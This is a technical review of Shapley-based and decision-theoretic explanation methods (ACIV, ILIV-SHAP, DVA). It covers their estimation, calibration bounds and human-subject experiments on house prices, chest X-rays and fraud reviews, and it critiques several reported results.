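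The researchers found that the average wind speed often seemed useful to the model but did harm in practice. Its pre-DVA score was positive and its post-DVA score negative in 44.3% of cases, compared with 29.7% for the day of the week, the next highest feature. They then used post-DVA scores from 364 days to choose one harmful feature to hide from each model, and tested the effect on 101 later days. They found a feature to hide in 23 of the 25 models, and in 22 of those it was the average wind speed.

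Hiding the chosen feature increased earnings for 21 of the 23 models, by an average of $1.63 per megawatt-hour. Choosing the feature with SAGE instead made the price forecasts more accurate, but the battery earned $1.10 less than with the DVA choice. This is good evidence that more accurate forecasts can lead to less valuable decisions, but weaker evidence that DVA is generally better at finding harmful features, because all the models used the same data and the same 101 test days.

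The other case study was about where to station ambulances in Manhattan. A model predicted the number of emergency calls in each of 45 zones for the next hour, and an optimizer chose the locations. Three locations, each with a 2 km coverage radius, covered about 71% of calls. Withholding features from the model changed the coverage in only about 0.3% of the researchers' comparisons, because the optimizer almost always chose the same three locations.

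The method can also divide credit among design choices. With three locations and a radius of 1 km, coverage was 26.7%. Increasing the radius to 2 km added 44.7 percentage points, and using five locations instead of three added 12.7. Doing both added 63.4, which is 5.9 more than the sum of the separate gains. The Shapley value splits this extra gain equally, so the radius gets 47.7 points of credit and the number of locations gets 15.7. For an ambulance service, this breakdown may be more useful than knowing which feature changed the forecast.

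The table compares the methods using the house with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, where the person knows only *x*₁ and the model is always right. For DVA, the decision is to report the prediction as an estimate of the price. The ACIV and SAGE scores are averages over all houses.

| Method | Players | What the scores divide | Are human decisions the baseline? | Scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Model's features | Difference between the prediction and the average prediction | No | 1 and 1 |
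| ILIV-SHAP | Model's features | Gain to the benchmark from receiving the actual prediction instead of the average | Yes, but in this example they don't affect the scores | 2 and 2 |
| Shapley values of ACIV | Signals | Value that the signals add to human decisions | Yes | 0 and 1 |
| SAGE | Model's features | Reduction in the model's average loss | No | 1 and 1 |
| DVA | Features, design choices or both | Gain over the decision based on the average prediction | No | 2 and 2 |

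## How are the scores estimated from data, and how reliable are the estimates?

The rational benchmark assumes that the joint distribution of predictions, human decisions and states is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from past cases. For each case, Guo and colleagues need the model's prediction, a decision that a person made without seeing it, and the true state.

### The procedure

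Guo and colleagues train two estimators of the state, one using the prediction and the human decision and the other using the human decision alone. Either can be any kind of predictive model, such as a linear regression or a neural network. For each past case, they find the best decision according to each estimator and look up what those two decisions would have earned. The average difference over all cases is the estimated ACIV. For a single prediction, they average only over the cases with that prediction.

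To value a coalition, they give the first estimator the coalition prediction in place of the actual one:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{i:\,f(x_i)=z}\Bigl[u\bigl(\hat d(g_S(x),D_i),\omega_i\bigr)-u\bigl(\hat d_0(D_i),\omega_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *z* is the prediction to explain, *n*<sub>z</sub> is the number of past cases with that prediction, and the two hatted *d*'s are the decisions based on the first and second estimators.

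Suppose we have records of the umbrella decision on 1,000 days, and they match the true frequencies exactly. The model predicted rain on 440 days, and on 160 of these the person left the umbrella at home. The best decision on those 160 days is to take the umbrella under the first estimator and to leave it under the second. Taking it would have gained 100 points on each of 64 days and lost 50 on each of the other 96, a net gain of 1,600 points. Dividing this by 440 gives the 3.64 points found earlier.

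But the gain comes from only 160 days whose outcomes vary widely, so its standard error is about 2.1 points. Nearly three years of records would not be enough to rule out a value of zero.

The last step is to apply the Shapley formula, which is easy with six features because there are only 64 coalitions to value. With many more features, one has to add them in random orders and average the change in value each feature makes. The changes in each order add up to the same total, so sampling affects only how that total is divided among the features. Guo and colleagues expect the estimates to be fairly stable because the value should rise as features join, although it doesn't always rise. In the earlier case, where each feature lowered the value by 1 if it joined first and raised it by 1 if it joined second, 100 random orders would leave a standard error of 0.1 on scores whose true value is zero.

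### Estimating the coalition predictions

The coalition predictions are also estimates. Olsen and Christensen describe two ways to get them under conditional averaging. The first simulates plausible values for the missing features and averages the model's output. The second trains a regression model to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. With six features, the second method takes 62 regressions, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones.

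They compared many versions of both in a simulation with eight features and 1,000 training cases. Methods that assumed normally distributed features had an advantage when the features were normal, but did notably worse when they were not. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, was usually the best or close to it on the simulated and real data.

Squared-error payoffs magnify estimation errors at this stage. If a coalition prediction differs from the actual prediction by $50,000 and that difference is estimated at $55,000, the estimate of the coalition's loss of value is 21% too large.

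### Predictions that rarely repeat

The umbrella model has only two possible predictions, so each occurs hundreds of times. But a house-price model might predict $134,900 only once, and the average over cases with that prediction would then depend on a single sale.

One can round the predictions or include cases with similar predictions, but this mixes predictions that are worth different amounts. In the earlier example where the person knows only *x*₁, a prediction of 2 is worth 1.5 points. Averaging over all predictions between 1 and 3 would give about 1.3, because the predictions near 1 are worth less and are more common.

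The estimator can also overfit. If a prediction of $134,900 and a guess of $160,000 occur together only once, a flexible estimator can memorize that house's price and make the prediction look perfect. Guo and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which tests an estimator on cases it wasn't trained on. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, use cross-validation for the reverse problem, estimating what a radiologist adds to a model. They split the cases into five parts and evaluate each part with an estimator trained on the other four. On new cases the estimated value of a prediction can be negative, even though its true ILIV can't be.

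### Predictions the model never makes

Estimation is harder when a coalition prediction is a number that the model never produces. In the first example in the SHAP discussion, the four possible predictions were $100,000, $120,000, $140,000 and $200,000. For the large house with a garage, the coalition prediction was $170,000 with only the area known and $160,000 with only the garage known. No past case has either prediction, so the estimator has to determine what the benchmark should do with them without any matching records.

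Suppose that the model's prices are exactly right, that people make the same guess for every house, and that the payoff is minus the squared error. A linear estimator would treat $170,000 as a price of $170,000. A decision tree might treat it like the nearest prediction in the records, but $140,000 and $200,000 are equally near. The choice changes the scores:

| How the estimator treats new predictions | Area's share of the credit | Garage's share |
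|---|---|---|
| Uses them as they are | 60% | 40% |
| Treats $160,000 as $140,000, and $170,000 as $200,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Treats both as $140,000 | 50% | 50% |

All three estimators are exactly right for every prediction the model makes, so no test on past cases could distinguish them. The problem should be smaller for a model whose predictions vary continuously, because coalition predictions are averages and tend to fall in the middle of the model's range.

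### Pooling people together

Guo and colleagues pool the decisions of many people, so the estimators don't account for who made each one. Suppose half the people in the umbrella example are always right about the weather, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Pooled, they are right 80% of the time, so the model's estimated ACIV is 1.6, as before. With a separate estimator for each group, the ACIV is 0 for the first and 14 for the second, an average of 7. The pooled estimate is much lower because pooling requires the benchmark to treat every umbrella left at home the same way, regardless of who left it.

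Shah and colleagues avoid this by training a separate estimator for each radiologist and each of five conditions. This leaves only about 350 X-rays per estimator, and the same approach would hardly be possible for participants who each priced 12 houses.

Averages can also mislead about how well people and AI work together. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) points out that people with AI can, on average, outperform both the average person alone and the AI alone, even if no person-AI pair does better than its stronger member. This happens if weak decision-makers copy the AI and strong ones ignore it.

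### A bound from calibration

Guo and colleagues offer one theoretical guarantee, which depends on calibration. An estimator is calibrated if an event happens on 30% of the occasions when the estimator gives it a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. The theorem is

$$\mathrm{ACIV}^{*} - \widehat{\mathrm{ACIV}} \;\le\; 2\,(u_{\max}-u_{\min})\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

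The ECE is that of the first estimator, and the bracket is the range of possible payoffs. ACIV* is what the estimate would be after correcting both estimators' decisions as well as possible in hindsight. Each correction has to apply everywhere the same decision occurs, such as "whenever you would leave the umbrella, take it". The payoff gained from these corrections is called swap regret, and Guo and colleagues take the definition from *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024). For proper scoring rules, swap regret equals the payoff gained by recalibrating the probabilities, according to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025).

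ACIV is the first estimator's payoff minus the second's, so the shortfall is the first estimator's swap regret minus the second's. Because the second regret can't be negative, the shortfall is at most the first estimator's swap regret.

The other step, from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), shows that the first regret is at most twice the calibration error times the payoff range. Suppose the payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the estimator states a probability that is wrong by *e*. Each decision's expected payoff is then wrong by at most *e*. The chosen decision may be worth up to *e* less than it seemed, and the best alternative up to *e* more. Because the chosen decision seemed at least as good as the alternative, the loss is at most 2*e*.

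In the umbrella example, an estimate of 30% when the true chance is 40% leads to leaving the umbrella at home. The bound on the loss is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20 points, and the actual loss is 10.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem limits only how far the estimated ACIV can fall below the true value. An error in the second estimator makes the human decisions look less informative than they are, which raises the estimate. The same argument with the roles reversed limits this error, but it uses the second estimator's ECE, so the calibration of both estimators is worth checking.

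Good calibration isn't enough to make the estimate accurate, either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency has zero calibration error. If the first umbrella estimator always predicted 40%, the estimated ACIV would be −30 − (−14) = −16. If only the second always predicted 40%, it would be −12.4 − (−30) = 17.6. The true value is 1.6, but the shortfall in the theorem is zero in both cases, because the theorem compares the estimate with the best use of what the estimators learned and doesn't account for what they failed to learn.

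Shah and colleagues tested the effect of miscalibration in simulations where human input could never change the best decision. With a well-fitted estimator, they correctly found no value in any case. After shifting its log-odds by 1, which turns a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%, they wrongly found value in 23% to 40% of cases. Their method uses the estimated probabilities both to choose decisions and to score them. Guo and colleagues' procedure scores decisions by actual outcomes, so it should be less vulnerable to this error.

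The theorem also covers only yes-or-no states, so it doesn't apply to the house prices. Because it covers only averages over all predictions, it doesn't limit the error in a single prediction's ILIV or in a feature's score. An average calibration error of 0.026 could mean an error of 0.26 on a tenth of the cases and none on the rest.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the ECE can't be estimated from data in many practical cases. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* of a perfectly calibrated estimator whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. In any finite sample each probability occurs once, so its "actual frequency" is 0 or 1. The measured ECE would be about 0.48 however large the sample, so the bound would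 allow an error of almost the entire payoff range.

One established remedy is to round the probabilities into bins. Twice the ECE of the rounded probabilities is a valid bound, as long as the decisions also use the rounded probabilities. The best number of bins is roughly the cube root of the number of cases, or 10 for 1,000 cases. With that many bins, making the sampling error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many cases. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure called Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, which gives a similar guarantee and has a sampling error that shrinks almost as fast as possible.

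### Three estimators on the X-ray data

Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of estimator on the chest X-rays. Each predicted cardiac dysfunction from features of the images, and the payoff was again the Brier score. They measured the values as gains over having no information, not over the radiologists' reports, so the comparison doesn't directly show how stable the complementary values are.

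| Estimator | Average payoff | ECE | Bound (2 × ECE) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.0757 |

The highest estimate is 43% above the lowest. The bound is about half the estimate for gradient boosting and nearly as large as the estimate for the neural network.

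The actual shortfall from miscalibration is probably much smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues show that with squared-error payoffs, the shortfall equals the average *squared* calibration error. If every probability from gradient boosting were wrong by 0.026, the shortfall would be 0.0007 instead of 0.052. With threshold payoffs, the shortfall can be zero. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe forecasts of 40% and 60% when the true chances of rain are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same decisions with the forecasts as with the true chances.

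Guo and colleagues conclude from the comparison that ECE is a good guide to the quality of the estimate, because gradient boosting had the lowest ECE and the highest value. This evidence is weak because linear regression had the worst ECE but the second-highest value, and a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Subtracting the estimated value from the average payoff should give the payoff with no information, which doesn't depend on the estimator. The results are 0.748, 0.733 and 0.777, and the first two are impossibly low, because always answering 50% earns 0.75. Guo and colleagues may have calculated the two columns on different sets of cases. With a common baseline, the neural network would have the highest value, and the three estimates would differ by only 0.019, as the payoffs do.

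### When the payoff function is uncertain

Even a perfect estimate applies to only one payoff function, and people often don't know exactly which one to use. Doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a young patient and an old one. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether one model is better than another under every possible payoff function.

For a yes-or-no state, it is enough to check a simple family called V-shaped scoring rules. Each rule has a threshold μ, and all that matters is whether the reported probability *d* is above it. For μ up to one half,

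$$S_\mu(d,\omega)=\begin{cases}\dfrac12-\dfrac12\cdot\dfrac{\omega-\mu}{1-\mu} & d\le\mu\\[2ex]\dfrac12+\dfrac12\cdot\dfrac{\omega-\mu}{1-\mu} & d>\mu\end{cases}$$

and higher thresholds mirror this. The name comes from the graph of the best expected payoff against the belief, which is a V with its lowest point at μ. The umbrella decision is the rule with μ = 1/3. Being above the threshold instead of below it gains 1 if it rains and loses 0.5 if it stays dry, which is the umbrella payoff divided by 100.

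Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no state is a weighted sum of V-shaped rules, apart from terms that don't affect comparisons. Since every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule, a model that is at least as good at every threshold is at least as good for every decision. It is then "Blackwell more informative", after the statistician David Blackwell. When the models complement human decisions, the condition is

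$$R_\mu(D,V_1)\ge R_\mu(D,V_2)\quad\text{for every }\mu$$

The value of the human decisions alone cancels out of the comparison, so errors in the second estimator can't affect the ranking.

Many pairs of models have no such ranking. Suppose it rains on 40% of days and the person's decisions contain no information. Model A gives a definite warning on half of the rainy days, and model B gives a definite all-clear on half of the dry days. With the usual umbrella payoffs, A is worth 10 points and B is worth 15. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day lost 80 points and getting wet lost 20, A would be worth 4 points and B would be worth 0.

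On the X-ray data, Guo and colleagues tested thresholds in steps of 0.01. At every threshold, VisionTransformer added the most to the radiologists' labels and Inception-v3 the least. A hospital choosing between these models could therefore prefer VisionTransformer without first agreeing on how heavily to weigh a missed diagnosis. But the differences under the Brier score were slight, so the estimation errors described above might change the ranking. The check is also less practical for other kinds of state. Kleinberg and colleagues show that with four or more possible outcomes, no family of rules with a finite number of parameters can play the same role.

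A ranking doesn't show how much the better model is worth. Shah and colleagues measured what each of five radiologists could add to a model for each of five conditions, or 25 combinations. At a decision threshold of one half, the radiologist's reading could change the best decision for at least some patients in all 25. At five sixths, it could do so in only 7, even with the same readings and model predictions.

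The ranking of models doesn't carry over to features, either. In the earlier example, with a 50% forecast of rain and a person whose decisions contain no information, humidity scored 12.5 and wind −12.5. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day lost 150 points instead of 50, taking one would be worthwhile only when the chance of rain was above 60%. The correct benchmark decision would then be to leave it at home, and only the coalition prediction of 70%, from humidity alone, would lead to the wrong choice. Humidity would score −12.5 and wind 12.5. One could calculate the feature scores at every threshold, and an order that held at all of them would hold for any payoff function, but no such order exists in this example.

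## Do people decide better when shown these explanations?

In the main test of ILIV-SHAP, people who saw its highlights improved their guesses by about one percentage point more than people who saw only SHAP scores, but only with a model that the researchers had designed to use information the participants didn't have. With the other model, the people who saw the highlights improved by about one point less.

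### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the United States through Prolific and asked each of them to guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames. After guessing all 12, participants began a second round, in which they saw a model's prediction for each house and could revise their guess. This produced 5,052 pairs of guesses.

Judging from the screenshots, the researchers seem to have disguised the number of years from the remodelling to 2025 as Feature X and the quality rating as Feature Y, multiplying each by 20. A house built in 2007, for example, has an X of 360, which is 18 times 20. The house from 1900, with an X of 380 and a Y of 100, would then have a remodelling date of 2006 and a middling rating of 5 for its materials. Participants saw only the numbers, so they couldn't tell whether a high X was good or bad.

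The high-ACIV model learned from all six features, to which the researchers added noise, while the low-ACIV model learned only from the four features that people could read. The two models were about equally accurate, so a difference in people's results couldn't simply come from one model being better.

Participants saw one of the two models, chosen at random, with one of three displays. The first showed only the prediction. The second added SHAP scores. The third showed the same scores but listed the features in order of their ILIV-SHAP scores, highlighted those above the threshold, and included the note about human-complementary information. Guo and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that people would do better with the high-ACIV model and that, with this model, they would do better with the third display than with either of the others.

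They measured how much each person's average percentage error fell between the rounds. For a house that sold for $140,000, a first guess of $160,000 is 14.3% too high and a revised guess of $150,000 is 7.1% too high, so the error fell by 7.1 percentage points. The table shows the average reductions in the published ICLR version and the May 2025 version.

| Model | Display | ICLR 2026 | May 2025 (95% interval) |
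|---|---|---|---|
| High ACIV | ILIV-SHAP and SHAP | 6.94 | 7.11 (6.57 to 7.65) |
| | SHAP | 5.88 | 5.20 (4.53 to 5.87) |
| | Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.50 (5.86 to 7.14) |
| | All three | 6.24 | 6.27 (5.91 to 6.63) |
| Low ACIV | ILIV-SHAP and SHAP | 5.31 | 5.83 (5.17 to 6.49) |
| | SHAP | 6.22 | – |
| | Prediction only | 6.33 | – |
| | All three | 5.96 | 5.65 (5.26 to 6.05) |

In the ICLR figures for the high-ACIV model, the ILIV-SHAP group gained 1.06 points more than the SHAP group and 0.98 more than the group that saw only the prediction, so SHAP scores alone made practically no difference. One point is $1,400 on the $140,000 house.

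With the low-ACIV model, the ILIV-SHAP group gained 0.91 points less than the SHAP group and 1.02 less than the group with only the prediction. This nearly cancels the effect with the other model, so averaged over both models, the highlights changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Anyone who wants to use ILIV-SHAP would therefore first need to find out whether their model adds much information to human decisions.

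All six groups saw a prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have improved just from a second look at the same houses. The outcome also compares people with their own first guesses, not with the model alone, so someone who ignored the houses in the second round and copied every prediction could have shown a large improvement.

The incentives were also weak. Participants got $3 plus a bonus of up to $3. The bonus fell by $1 for every 3 billion squared dollars of average squared error over both rounds. Someone who was typically off by $40,000 in the first round and $30,000 in the second would earn about 12 cents more than if they hadn't improved.

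The bonus and the highlights both depended on squared differences in dollars, while the outcome was percentage error. A 10% error counts the same in the results for a $100,000 house as for a $400,000 one, but it reduces the bonus by only one-sixteenth as much for the cheaper house. The highlights probably helped most with houses whose predicted prices were far from the average, which aren't necessarily the houses with the largest percentage errors.

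### What else could explain the gain

The researchers made the high-ACIV model complement people by giving it two features that people couldn't interpret, which is a sensible way to test whether ILIV-SHAP works under favorable conditions. But a fraud analyst or a doctor can usually interpret the features on the screen, and the model may instead add a better weighting of familiar facts or a combination nobody had thought of. People may find it harder to use an explanation that highlights a familiar fact than one that highlights a feature they can't interpret.

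The third display also differed from the second in the order of the features, the highlighting, and the note, and the results don't show which of these mattered. Perhaps the note alone would have been enough, since it told people that the model had information they didn't, which was true of the high-ACIV model.

More importantly, no group saw highlights chosen by a different rule. The researchers could have highlighted the largest SHAP scores, an especially relevant comparison because the human baseline may do little more than rescale the ILIV-SHAP scores. They could also have highlighted X and Y every time, which requires no calculation, or highlighted features at random.

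Even random highlighting can help people decide better. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, and most of the benefit may have come from making people read more carefully. The extra point in the house-price experiment could have a similar cause.

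The low-ACIV results provide some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If highlights made people pay more attention or trust the model more, they should have helped with both models, because both were about equally accurate. Instead, the highlights were associated with a larger gain for one model and a smaller gain for the other.

But the number of highlights may have differed between the models, because the threshold was fixed and a model that adds less information will generally have lower ILIV-SHAP scores. Participants who saw few highlights may have concluded that the prediction contained nothing new and kept their first guess. This would have been a mistake, since even a model with a low ACIV can improve the guesses of someone who uses their own information badly. If participants did this, they were using the highlights to judge when to rely on the model, and a single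 line showing the prediction's total ILIV might have worked as well.

The SHAP scores in the screenshots are also inconsistent. Subtracting the sum of a house's scores from its prediction should give the model's average prediction. For the house that the high-ACIV model predicts at $134,900, this gives $157,200. For another house, which the same model predicts at $286,100, the scores add up to +$56,700, which gives an average of $229,400. A model has only one average prediction, so at least one set of scores breaks the efficiency axiom. Unless the screenshots are mock-ups, some participants saw charts whose scores didn't add up as SHAP scores should, which may partly explain why SHAP alone didn't help.

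### How precise the estimates are

The significance tests in the ICLR version treat each guess as an independent observation, so groups of 70 and 79 participants count as 840 and 948 observations. But 12 guesses by one person provide less information than 12 guesses by different people, because some people follow the model closely on every house and others hardly use it. The confidence intervals in that version appear to have the same problem.

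The size of the error depends on how similar each person's 12 results are. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the variance of a group's average is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2 times as large as the tests assume. The 840 observations then carry about as much information as 260 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 80% wider. If the correlation is 0.5, the intervals should be about two and a half times as wide. A one-point difference between groups of about 70 people could easily be much less certain than it looks.

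The estimates also changed considerably between versions, although both report 421 participants. With the high-ACIV model, the advantage of ILIV-SHAP over SHAP alone fell from 1.91 points to 1.06, while its advantage over the prediction alone rose from 0.61 to 0.98. SHAP scores seemed to do harm in the May version, with a reduction 1.3 points smaller than for the prediction alone, but this difference nearly disappeared in the ICLR version.

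For the low-ACIV model, the direction of the difference changed between the May and ICLR versions. The overall figure of 5.65 in the May version is consistent with a simple average of the three displays, as is the overall figure for the high-ACIV model. If it is one, the two displays without ILIV-SHAP average 5.56, slightly less than the 5.83 with it. In the ICLR version, the figure with ILIV-SHAP is about a point lower than with the other two displays.

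The statistical model in the May version may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues fitted a regression to the percentage errors in which both the average error and the spread of the errors depend on the group, the round and the participant. For the spread σ, the formula is

$$\log \sigma = \alpha_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{round}} + u_{\text{participant}}$$

The formula for the average error has the same three parts. Neither formula has a term for the combination of group and round, so the second round changes the spread by the same proportion in every group. If errors shrink by a third, a group with an average error of 21% improves by 7 percentage points and a group with an average error of 15% improves by 5. The first group would seem to have benefited more from its display, even though it ended up with larger errors.

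If the researchers fitted the formula as printed, the May figures are not good evidence about the explanations. They describe this regression as preregistered, but the later estimates differ, so some part of the analysis presumably changed after the first results were known. In that case, the preregistration protects less than usual against chance findings.

Repeating the experiment with more people and a second highlighting rule would help more than analyzing the same data again. The group's follow-up, *ComplLLM*, trains a language model to produce information that complements existing decisions, so it doesn't test whether the house-price result holds up.

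### Does a higher ACIV lead to larger gains?

The first registered hypothesis was about ACIV itself. In the ICLR version, people gained 6.24 points with the high-ACIV model and 5.96 with the low-ACIV one, a difference that isn't significant (*p* = 0.555). Correcting for the repeated guesses would almost certainly further weaken the evidence for a difference.

Even this small difference comes entirely from the groups that saw ILIV-SHAP. People who saw SHAP scores did better with the low-ACIV model by 0.34 points, and those who saw only the prediction did better with it by 0.37. The second comparison is the most direct test of ACIV as a way to choose a model, because only the predictions differed between the groups. The result was in the wrong direction, though a gap this small may well be due to chance.

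This result counts against the May abstract's practical claim that ACIV can "identify which AI model will best complement human decisions", because choosing by ACIV would have led to the wrong model for the participants who saw no ILIV-SHAP highlights. It doesn't refute the theory, since real people may leave most of a model's ACIV unused.

Guo and colleagues also offer observational evidence from data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. The data contain 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four kinds of yes-or-no question: Art, Sarcasm, Census and Cities. People stated how confident they were, saw an AI's confidence, and could then change their answer. The payoff was again based on squared error, so the errors below are the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth.

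| Task | ACIV of the AI's advice | People's error alone | Error with advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

These four results only weakly support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that ACIV predicts how much people improve. Art ranks first and Sarcasm second on both ACIV and reduction, but Cities has the lowest ACIV and a reduction two and a half times as large as that of Census. If ACIV were unrelated to the order of the reductions, the two orders would still match at least this closely one time in six. The correlation between the two columns is 0.69, which isn't unusual for four unrelated pairs of numbers.

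A simpler measure, the size of people's errors before they saw any advice, ranks the tasks in the same order as ACIV and correlates more strongly with the reductions in error, at 0.85. The results may only show that people improve more when they have more room to improve. To separate this effect from that of the information the AI adds, one would need tasks where people do badly but the AI has nothing to add, or where they do fairly well and the AI still has a lot to add.

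The reductions also show how little of the available information people used. The reduction equals 37% of the ACIV in Cities, 33% in Art, 23% in Sarcasm, and 12% in Census. These percentages aren't strictly shares of the information used, because advice can also help people make better use of what they already know. Still, differences this large suggest that people's response to advice matters at least as much as the amount of information in it. One model would need a much higher ACIV than another before one could be confident that people would do better with it.

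### Explanations for people who already have the facts

The house-price participants already had all six features and the prediction, so an explanation could help them only by making up for the ways in which people fall short of an ideal decision-maker. *Explanations are a Means to an End* turns this into a procedure for testing explanations. With *X* for everything known about the case and *D* for people's decisions without the explanation, Guo and colleagues calculate three values:

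| Value | How to calculate it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | Most that anyone could gain from reading each case perfectly |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*D*) | Part of this gain that isn't already in people's decisions |
| Behavioral | Average payoff with the explanation, minus average payoff without it | What people really gained |

The first two values don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can calculate them before running a study to see whether an explanation could improve decisions. If reading the cases better would hardly improve decisions, there is no reason to expect an explanation to help.

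An explanation can help by adding useful information, such as the outcomes of similar past cases, or by helping people make better use of the information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of person who reads the features inaccurately and another who forms the right belief but doesn't choose the best action. An explanation might show the first how a feature relates to the outcome and help the second judge whether the prediction is likely to be correct.

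The disguised features in the house-price study are an extreme case of the first problem. For the house with a prediction of $286,100, the chart gave Feature Y a score of +$31,700. A participant who had guessed $160,000 could have attributed $31,700 of the gap to a feature they couldn't read, then judged whether the living area and garage justified the rest. But the plain SHAP chart also showed this score, and with the high-ACIV model, people who saw that chart gained no more than those who saw only the prediction. They either didn't use the score or got the same benefit from the prediction.

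Guo and colleagues tried the procedure on two earlier studies. In the hotel review study, people's unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available value, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Besides the two kinds of highlighting, showing people similar reviews raised accuracy by 8 points (4 to 11). In the other study, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, people decided whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and nearly all of them contained almost no information beyond that in people's decisions.

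Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure. That is plausible, but their argument explains two results that were already known, and the match isn't perfect. On book reviews, highlighting the reasons for the model's preferred answer raised accuracy by 1 point. This was the only explanation with some complementary information, but an alternative with almost none raised accuracy by the same amount.

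The estimate for the hotel reviews also seems optimistic. If a gain of about 0.1 in accuracy is a fifth of the available value, the full value is about 0.5, which would take an ideal reader from guessing to classifying every review correctly. Both figures are rounded, so the real value may be lower. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar texts to make the calculation feasible. They warn that the benchmark is then no longer a strict upper limit if participants see the original texts, as happened in these studies.

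A third demonstration used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Qwen3-14B was given descriptions of up to five patterns active inside that model. One or two descriptions didn't raise its accuracy, while three, four and five raised it by 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. An ideal decision-maker would get nearly all the value from the first three. This shows how the method can detect unused information, but results from a simulated judge aren't evidence about how people read explanations.

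### Shapley scores in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight kinds of Shapley explanation with no explanation in a setting closer to ordinary practice, although only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and the health of pregnant women. The interface showed a model's risk score, a chart of the four largest Shapley scores, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up each case's features, which the researchers had not disguised.

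Each person saw different kinds of explanation on different cases, in random order. The researchers adjusted for repeated answers by the same person, which is better than treating every answer as independent.

The estimated odds of a correct decision were 24% lower with marginal averaging than with no explanation, and 19% higher with a variant that draws each absent feature separately, but neither difference is reliable. For the second variant, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would allow anything from 71% to 84% with one. So the lack of a reliable improvement, which agrees with the meta-analysis of human–AI teams, doesn't rule out a gain of several percentage points for a particular variant. A study of this size might also have missed a gain as small as the one Guo and colleagues report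 for house prices.

The explanations had clearer effects on how people felt about their decisions. The variant that draws each feature separately raised the odds that people called an explanation clear by 52% relative to the average, while setting absent features to zero lowered them by 43%. Confidence rose most with conditional averaging and with the variants that compare the case with an average case (49% higher odds) or with one that would get a different prediction (55% higher odds). For the variant rated clearest, the estimated rise in confidence was only 20% and wasn't significant.

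Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a bad sign, particularly if an analyst's confidence determines whether anyone checks the case again. But it doesn't prove that people deferred more to the model, because they may have made the same decisions with more confidence. Direct evidence of automation bias would be that explanations led to more mistakes on the cases where the model was wrong.

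The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely people were to decide correctly, and this effect was much larger than that of any explanation. Some of these cases were probably hard for everyone, but the same pattern would also appear if people relied heavily on the score and the chart seldom helped them notice when the score was wrong.

The audit also tested whether the usual technical measures of a good explanation predict what people think of it. These measures include how quickly a prediction becomes uncertain when the highest-scoring features are removed, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few features. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. Highlighting with ILIV-SHAP also directs attention to a few features, so a developer can't assume that it will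 make a chart easier to use, even if the highlighted features are the right ones.
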